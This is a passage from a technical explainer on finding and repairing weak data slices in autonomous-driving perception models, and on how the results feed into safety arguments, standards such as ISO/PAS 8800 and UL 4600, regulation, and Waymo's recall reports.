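*MiMu* (2025) found that models rely more on strong shortcuts, such as backgrounds, than on weak ones, such as watermarks. When the training data contained both, performance was between the results for each shortcut alone, which suggests that the shortcuts compete.

Alavi works out the consequences for a simple linear model. Each cue has a strength, which is added to the total when the cue is usual and subtracted when it is unusual. The model is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the car's shape has a strength of 3, the background 4 and the object 2.

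| Test image | Before repair | Object repaired | Background repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues usual | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Unusual background | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Unusual object | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Both unusual | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Repairing a cue stops it from influencing the model's answer. Before any repair, the model is right about a car on an unusual background only because the other object in the image helps. Repairing the object cue removes that help, so the model now gets such cars wrong. Repairing the background cue instead makes every answer right, although the model still uses the object. In this setup, the engineer should therefore repair the strongest shortcut first and can stop once the true feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined.

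One repair raises the lowest total in the table from −3 to −1, and the other raises it to 1. Alavi proves that removing a shortcut never lowers the worst group's accuracy in this simple model, although other groups can get worse. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since performance on images with two unusual cues improved under each partial repair.

Alavi also tested the idea on real bird photographs with a watermark as a second shortcut. Repairing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4% but lowered accuracy on images with only an unusual watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Repairing both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. But when 5% of the edited images contained a different type of bird and kept the old label, worst-group accuracy after the background repair was only 63.4%, lower than with no repair.

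The Whac-A-Mole study shows that an engineer who repairs a weak slice has to retest the slices the repair was not meant to change, but it is not a good reason to leave weak slices alone. Worst-group accuracy can't replace those tests, because it can rise while accuracy on several other groups falls.

### Regression testing

A regression is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. To find regressions, the engineer runs both models on the same images and compares their answers image by image.

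| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,700 | 300 |
| Old model wrong | 500 | 500 |

The new model corrects 500 errors and makes 300 new ones, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. That split is far too uneven to be chance, so the gain is almost certainly real. But the new model may be more dangerous if most of the corrected errors were false alarms from parked cars and most of the new ones are missed pedestrians.

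The engineer should sort the 300 regressions by slice. Suppose a slice of 300 dusk images contains 12 new errors and 4 corrections. Its error rate has risen by 2.7 percentage points, and a split at least this uneven towards new errors would occur by chance about 4% of the time. That justifies collecting more dusk images, though if the engineer checks 50 slices, a couple would look this bad by chance.

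Some regressions would occur without the repair. Training starts from random values, so training the old model again on the same data also changes some answers. If that alone produces errors on 250 images the model used to get right, the repair is probably responsible for few of the 300 new errors. Training several copies of each model makes the comparison fairer, but the developer will deploy only one copy, so its regressions matter whatever their cause.

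A team can write its release rules before it trains the new model. It might require that no named slice gets worse by more than one percentage point and that the model passes every case on a list of past serious failures. The list helps catch old faults that return, but a perfect score on it is weak evidence that the model will do well on new images, because the team has worked on those same cases many times.

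### Keeping test slices fresh

A model trained on images from a slice can memorise them, so a good score on those images no longer shows that it can handle new ones. In its worst group, Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary model classified 99.9% of the training portraits correctly, but only 41.1% of the test portraits.

Images that the model never trained on can also become a less reliable test when they are reused to choose between repairs. Suppose an engineer tries 20 repairs and measures each on the same 200 rainy-night images. If all 20 models have a true error rate of 20% and their errors are independent, the best will typically show about 15%. The engineer would pick that model and report a five-point improvement that does not exist. In practice, versions of a model share many errors, so the exaggeration will usually be smaller, but it grows with the number of attempts.

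A team therefore needs separate images for finding weak slices, for repairing them and for the final test. It should divide the images by journey, patient or hospital rather than one by one. Similarly, the upper limit that Alavi's method calculates for a repaired model's error holds only for data that the search for shortcuts never used.

Testers can give the people repairing the model a written description of the slice, such as "pedestrians on wet roads at night", but withhold the final test images. The repairers then have to collect their own examples, so the test shows whether the repair works on the condition in general. Testers should also include similar conditions, such as wet roads at dusk, in case the model has learned only a narrow version of the slice.

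Each time the team uses a final test set to choose between models, the set becomes less independent. The team can limit how often it uses the set, move old test images to the regression set and collect replacements. Collecting replacements takes a lot of driving when the slice is rare. If rainy nights make up 3% of ordinary driving images, the team needs to collect about 10,000 images to get 300 of rainy nights, unless it sends cars out specially when it rains.

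## How do debugging results enter a safety argument?

Suppose the final test shows that a repaired detector still misses 2% of pedestrians on rainy nights. To judge whether the car is safe enough, the developer also needs to know how often the car encounters pedestrians on rainy nights, whether another part of the system catches the misses, and what happens when nothing does.

### From a missed pedestrian to an injury

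A rough estimate multiplies four quantities for each slice:

$$\text{harm per year} = N \times m \times u \times h$$

Here *N* is the number of encounters a year, *m* is the share the detector misses, *u* is the share of those misses that no other component catches, and *h* is the average harm from an uncaught miss. The table compares two slices for an invented fleet.

| | Crossing a city street on a rainy night | Walking on an unlit motorway |
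|---|---|---|
| Encounters a year | 1,000 | 5 |
| Detector misses | 2%, or 20 | 40%, or 2 |
| Laser scanner also misses | 10% of these, or 2 | 50% of these, or 1 |
| Deaths per uncaught miss | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.04 | 0.8 |

The city slice produces ten times as many misses, but the motorway slice causes 20 times as many deaths, because cars there travel much faster. This ranking depends on the estimate that the fleet meets someone on an unlit motorway five times a year. If the true rate is less than once in four years, the city slice is the more dangerous one. The rate has to come from driving records, which contain few examples of rare situations. A test set can't supply it, because testers often collect extra images of rare conditions.

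The miss rate has to be measured per encounter, but most vision tests measure it per image. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures of each pedestrian before the car must brake, and two detectors each miss the pedestrian in 20% of pictures. If the first detector's misses are independent, it misses someone in all ten pictures about once in 10 million encounters. If the second always misses the same fifth of pedestrians, perhaps those in dark coats, it fails in 20% of encounters.

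A developer can add up the harm over all slices only if the slices don't overlap. Listing both "night" and "rainy night" would count encounters on rainy nights twice. The same formula works for false positives, with *N* as the number of times the car passes something it could mistake for an obstacle and *h* as the harm from braking hard with another car close behind.

### Known and unknown hazards

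Carmakers use two main standards for safety analysis. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops working. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Most mispredictions fall under ISO 21448, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in heavy rain is usually still working as designed.

ISO 21448 groups driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The developer tries to shrink both hazardous groups, known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Debugging moves scenarios between groups.

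| Activity | Scenario before | Scenario after |
|---|---|---|
| A search or a field report reveals a dangerous failure | Unknown, hazardous | Known, hazardous |
| A repair works on fresh data | Known, hazardous | Known, not hazardous |
| The system passes a test on a new named slice | Unknown, not hazardous | Known, not hazardous |
| The developer installs a new model without retesting | Known, not hazardous | Unknown |

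A weak slice is not always a hazardous scenario, because a scenario includes the response of the whole car. If the laser scanner reliably finds the pedestrians that the camera model misses, the car may still stop in time. A car can also be dangerous in a scenario where its detector works perfectly.

Restricting the system's use works differently from a repair. The scenario stays just as hazardous, but the car should no longer meet it.

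### What the standards require

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles*, a document on AI in road vehicles that extends both standards. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is less formal than a full international standard, and ISO already lists it for revision. It sets out a life cycle for datasets, from safety analysis and requirements through design, verification and validation to maintenance. It also covers collecting data in the field, retraining and revalidating models, and periodically re-evaluating the safety argument.

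According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 emphasizes linking each safety requirement to a data requirement, in both directions. For example, a developer might link "misses at most 5% of pedestrians at dusk" to "the test set contains at least 1,800 pedestrians at dusk", which is about the number needed to show that the safety requirement is met when the measured miss rate is 4%. If someone later removes half the dusk images, the link shows which safety requirement is no longer supported.

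ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general limit on error rates. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. Each developer therefore has to build an argument for its own system. Hazard and risk analysis is also outside the document's scope and is part of the work on the whole vehicle.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example that requires 10,000 fully annotated images. Reviewers have to check that this number is large enough to represent the operational design domain. But if 3% of the images show rainy nights, that slice has only 300 images, which by the rule of three is too few to show an error rate below 1%. In the same example, generated images of hazardous shadows fill gaps in the test data, and the results are treated as objective evidence that the system is safe in extreme conditions. That conclusion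 is too strong unless the developer also shows that the detector behaves the same way on real shadows.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole product, including its data, machine learning and maintenance. It sets no pass mark for perception, so the developer has to choose and justify the limits. Someone independent must then assess the case. UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that test whether a claim in the safety case still holds on the road. For example, if a developer claims that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians at 20 metres, the indicator could be the miss rate among pedestrians that the laser scanner finds at that distance. A rate of 1 in 400 would disprove the claim even if nobody had been hurt.

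AMLAS, a free method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, covers only the machine-learning component. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the system and the scope of the argument.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, such as a maximum miss rate at a given distance.
3. Specify and collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
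4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify it on data that the development team has not used.
6. Integrate it into the system, and monitor its inputs and errors in operation.

Each stage has a template for part of the safety argument. Slice testing fits best in the fifth stage, and slice discovery in the fourth, when the team can still change the model.

### A short safety case for a pedestrian detector

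*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake. The case follows AMLAS, and both the case and the system are public. SMIRK runs in a simulator and has a deliberately narrow operational design domain, so its developers, unlike a carmaker, control what can appear on the road.

A case for a real detector could have the same basic structure, with a main claim, an argument that splits it into smaller claims, and evidence for each. Suppose the main claim is that the detector is safe enough for an emergency brake on city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and by night, without snow. The argument could split this into three smaller claims: the detector's requirements are strict enough, the detector meets them throughout these conditions, and the developer will notice if this stops being true.

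| Smaller claim | Evidence | Contribution of slice results |
|---|---|---|
| A miss rate of at most 5% per encounter makes the brake safe enough | Hazard analysis, encounter records, braking tests | None |
| The test data cover the stated conditions | Number of pedestrians per condition, checks of the labels | Can expose gaps |
| The detector meets the limit in every named slice | Tests on independent data, with the whole confidence interval below 5% | Direct support |
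| Repairs worked and did no harm elsewhere | Fresh images, comparison with the old model | Direct support |
| Failures outside the named slices add little risk | Random samples of ordinary driving | Weak support |
| The developer will notice new kinds of failure | Monitoring plan, trial reports | None |

Slice results can refute a claim more easily than they can support it. One confirmed weak slice, such as a 12% miss rate at dusk, disproves the third claim regardless of the other results. Twenty good results support that claim only for those 20 slices and provide almost no evidence for the fifth claim. Developers should therefore report every search, including those that found no weak slices, and the images and embeddings each one used, so that reviewers can judge what the searches could have missed.

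Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that slices are most useful in a safety argument when they follow the operational design domain. A slice such as "adult, partly hidden, at night" matches a condition that a safety expert has listed, and if the model fails on it, the developer knows what data to collect. Someone must first interpret a cluster from an embedding, and a reviewer would have to trust that interpretation.

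Named slices still depend on accurate labels. In earlier work, the same team found that CLIP labelled portraits well but did worse on pedestrians in street scenes, where people are in shadow, partly hidden or in unusual poses. Accurate labels matter most to a safety case in those conditions, so the evidence for each slice should include the results of checking its labels by hand.

### Duties in medicine and in the EU

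The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical devices with AI software in January 2025. It recommended that manufacturers report performance both overall and for relevant subgroups, for example by age, sex, disease severity, hospital and scanner, and describe how they will monitor the device after sale. FDA guidance gives the agency's interpretation of the law and does not bind manufacturers, and a draft is only proposed guidance.

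Breaking results down by age and sex would probably not have revealed the chest-drain failure, but breaking them down by disease severity might have, if the manufacturer had counted treated and untreated collapsed lungs separately. Somebody with medical knowledge therefore has to add the subgroups that matter for the particular disease to the standard list.

A manufacturer may also need regulatory permission to repair a model in a medical device. In December 2024, the FDA finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and the tests each new version must pass, and can then make those changes without a new application. The plan could cover retraining on a newly found weak slice, provided the tests also check the slices where the model already worked.

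The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes similar duties binding for high-risk systems. Under Article 10, training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also look for gaps and biases in the data. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but, like Article 10, sets no minimum score. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

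These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. The first date is for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants, and the second is for AI in products that already need safety approval. These articles largely do not cover cars, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate approval rules. However, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes AI rules for vehicles.

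### How failures on the road return as tests

In the US, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, filed six such reports between February 2024 and July 2026. Waymo wrote the accounts itself and gave no answer under "description of the cause" in any of them. But its defect descriptions often show which part of the system failed, and they are detailed enough for a tester to write new tests from them.

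On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide: the pole stood within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the driving surface; the perception system gave it a low "damage score"; it was in the car's intended path; and nothing else stood near it that the car would have avoided. The perception system was therefore at fault, and so was the map, which could have kept the car away from the pole. Waymo updated both in all 672 cars.

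A tester can vary each condition, such as the distance to the pole, its material and whether the map shows an edge. Repeating only the Phoenix alley scenario would reveal little about lamp posts or bollards. The tests should also include poles where the map shows no edge, because otherwise the corrected map could hide a remaining weakness in perception.

The fault is less clear in the next report, on collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes them to how the car detected the object or how it responded, without separating the two. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions, and Waymo reported nine more, none with injuries. An engineer would have to replay each collision and check whether the barrier appeared in the detector's output. If it did not, the case belongs in the detector's test set, in a slice such as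 "thin chain across a driveway". More images of chains may not help if the detector did find the barrier.

Waymo says the new software made such collisions much less likely, but the report does not include collision rates from before and after the update. The last of the 16 collisions occurred on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still rolling out the update, and the report does not include the software version that car was running.

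Some of the other recalls had little to do with recognising objects. In December 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, because the car's software mispredicted the truck's path. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the situation as exceptionally rare, yet a second Waymo car hit the same truck several minutes later. Risk estimates often treat encounters as independent, but cars with the same software in the same city can all fail on one unusual object.

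In April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, but drove on. The detector worked, so the fault was in planning. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report. A test for this failure has to measure whether the car stops, because the car would have passed a test of water detection.

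The school-bus recall involved a planning fault. Waymo's software already had a rule to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users would do in August 2025, the software began to treat cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove past while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September 2025, when Waymo's field monitoring identified it. Waymo later linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Testing the prediction method alone could have shown an improvement, so only a regression test of the whole car at a stopped school bus would have caught the fault.

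Waymo finished installing the fix in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, because most of the incidents under review had happened after that date (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Citations are a poor measure, because a car gets one only if somebody sees the violation and reports it. Better evidence would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally, which should be possible to calculate from the cars' recordings.

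Construction zones have been harder still. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into closed sections of freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first is a perception fault and the second a planning fault.

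New software reached all the cars by 29 June. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways over a series of construction-zone incidents, and the company stopped freeway driving across the US. It then issued another recall for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and was still developing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The June software evidently did not keep cars out of closed lanes in every situation. Signs, cones and barriers can mark a closure in many combinations, so a test set built from the Phoenix ramps would not have covered the cones near San Francisco.

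A second November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had been following the officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each of the two recalls covered 4,488 vehicles. The published accounts do not establish whether perception or planning was at fault. If the software did not retain the officer's signal once the officer was out of sight, this would resemble the failure in the Tempe crash, where the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. Tests on single images could not detect this error, because it depends on what the car saw several seconds before.

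### Can anyone show that no weak slices remain?

Any list of weak slices may be incomplete, however long it is, because every search method can miss some. Few people, for example, would have thought to list a pickup truck being towed backwards at an angle. Fixing every known failure can make a safety case look stronger than it is if readers take an empty list of open problems as proof that no failures remain.

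A developer can answer part of this objection by claiming only that all the failures outside the list together cause less harm than a stated limit. The safety case then doesn't need to show that no weak slices remain. Random samples of driving can provide evidence for this claim, because they contain listed and unlisted failures in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

Suppose reviewers check 300,000 randomly chosen encounters with pedestrians and find no dangerous misses. The true rate is then probably below 1 in 100,000. At five seconds each, the check takes about 420 hours. If the fleet has 50 million such encounters a year, there could still be up to 500 dangerous misses a year. Random sampling can therefore rule out common failures but not rare, deadly ones. Reviewers also need a way to see the people the cameras missed, such as laser data or later video frames.

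When a random sample contains failures, the developer can estimate what share of future failures will be of kinds not yet seen. A method from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimates this share as the fraction of sampled failures whose kind appears only once. If reviewers sort 200 randomly sampled failures by cause and 30 of them have a cause that no other failure in the sample shares, the estimate is 30/200, or 15%. The failures must come from random driving, not from a targeted search. The estimate also depends on how people sort the failures, and the students who described slices from Domino and PlaneSpot often disagreed. It does not measure how severe the unseen failures are.

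Developers should estimate the exposure to all unlisted hazards together, because these hazards may each be rare enough to go unnoticed but still be common in total. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual hazard, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million kilometres on average. A developer with 10 million kilometres of recordings will have no example of about 370 of them. Yet a car will meet some unusual hazard every 10,000 kilometres on average, and over a third of those encounters will involve a kind that is missing from the recordings.

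Redundancy helps with unknown failures because a second sensor can catch a miss even if nobody knows its cause. Suppose a camera model misses 2% of pedestrians and a laser scanner misses 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of pedestrians will be missed by both. If the scanner misses half of the people the camera model misses, perhaps because both struggle with people behind parked cars, the combined rate is 1%, ten times as high. A safety case should therefore use the measured rate of joint misses. Adding sensors does not fix a planning fault, such as driving into water that the car has already detected.

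A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates and triggers a cautious response when something looks wrong, such as an image unlike any in the training data or a tracked object that keeps changing class. It can catch failures that nobody listed, but it also raises false alarms. Suppose a fleet has 1,000,000 encounters, including 100 dangerous misses. A monitor that catches 80% of the misses and wrongly flags 1% of the other encounters will raise about 10,000 false alarms for 80 correct ones, so its response has to be mild, such as slowing down a little. The 20 misses it fails to catch would probably include confident errors on ordinary-looking images.

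Restricting the system's use protects against unknown failures more directly than the other measures. When Waymo kept its cars away from roads at risk of flooding, it avoided the known failure and any others that might occur on those roads in the same weather. The developer also needs simpler evidence, showing that the car stays out of the excluded conditions rather than that it handles them well. But the car, or the people supervising it, must recognise those conditions in time. Waymo can look up planned roadworks before a trip, but a crew that closes a lane after a crash gives no notice. A developer can exclude all freeways to be certain, as Waymo did in November 2026, but the service then can't take passengers on them.
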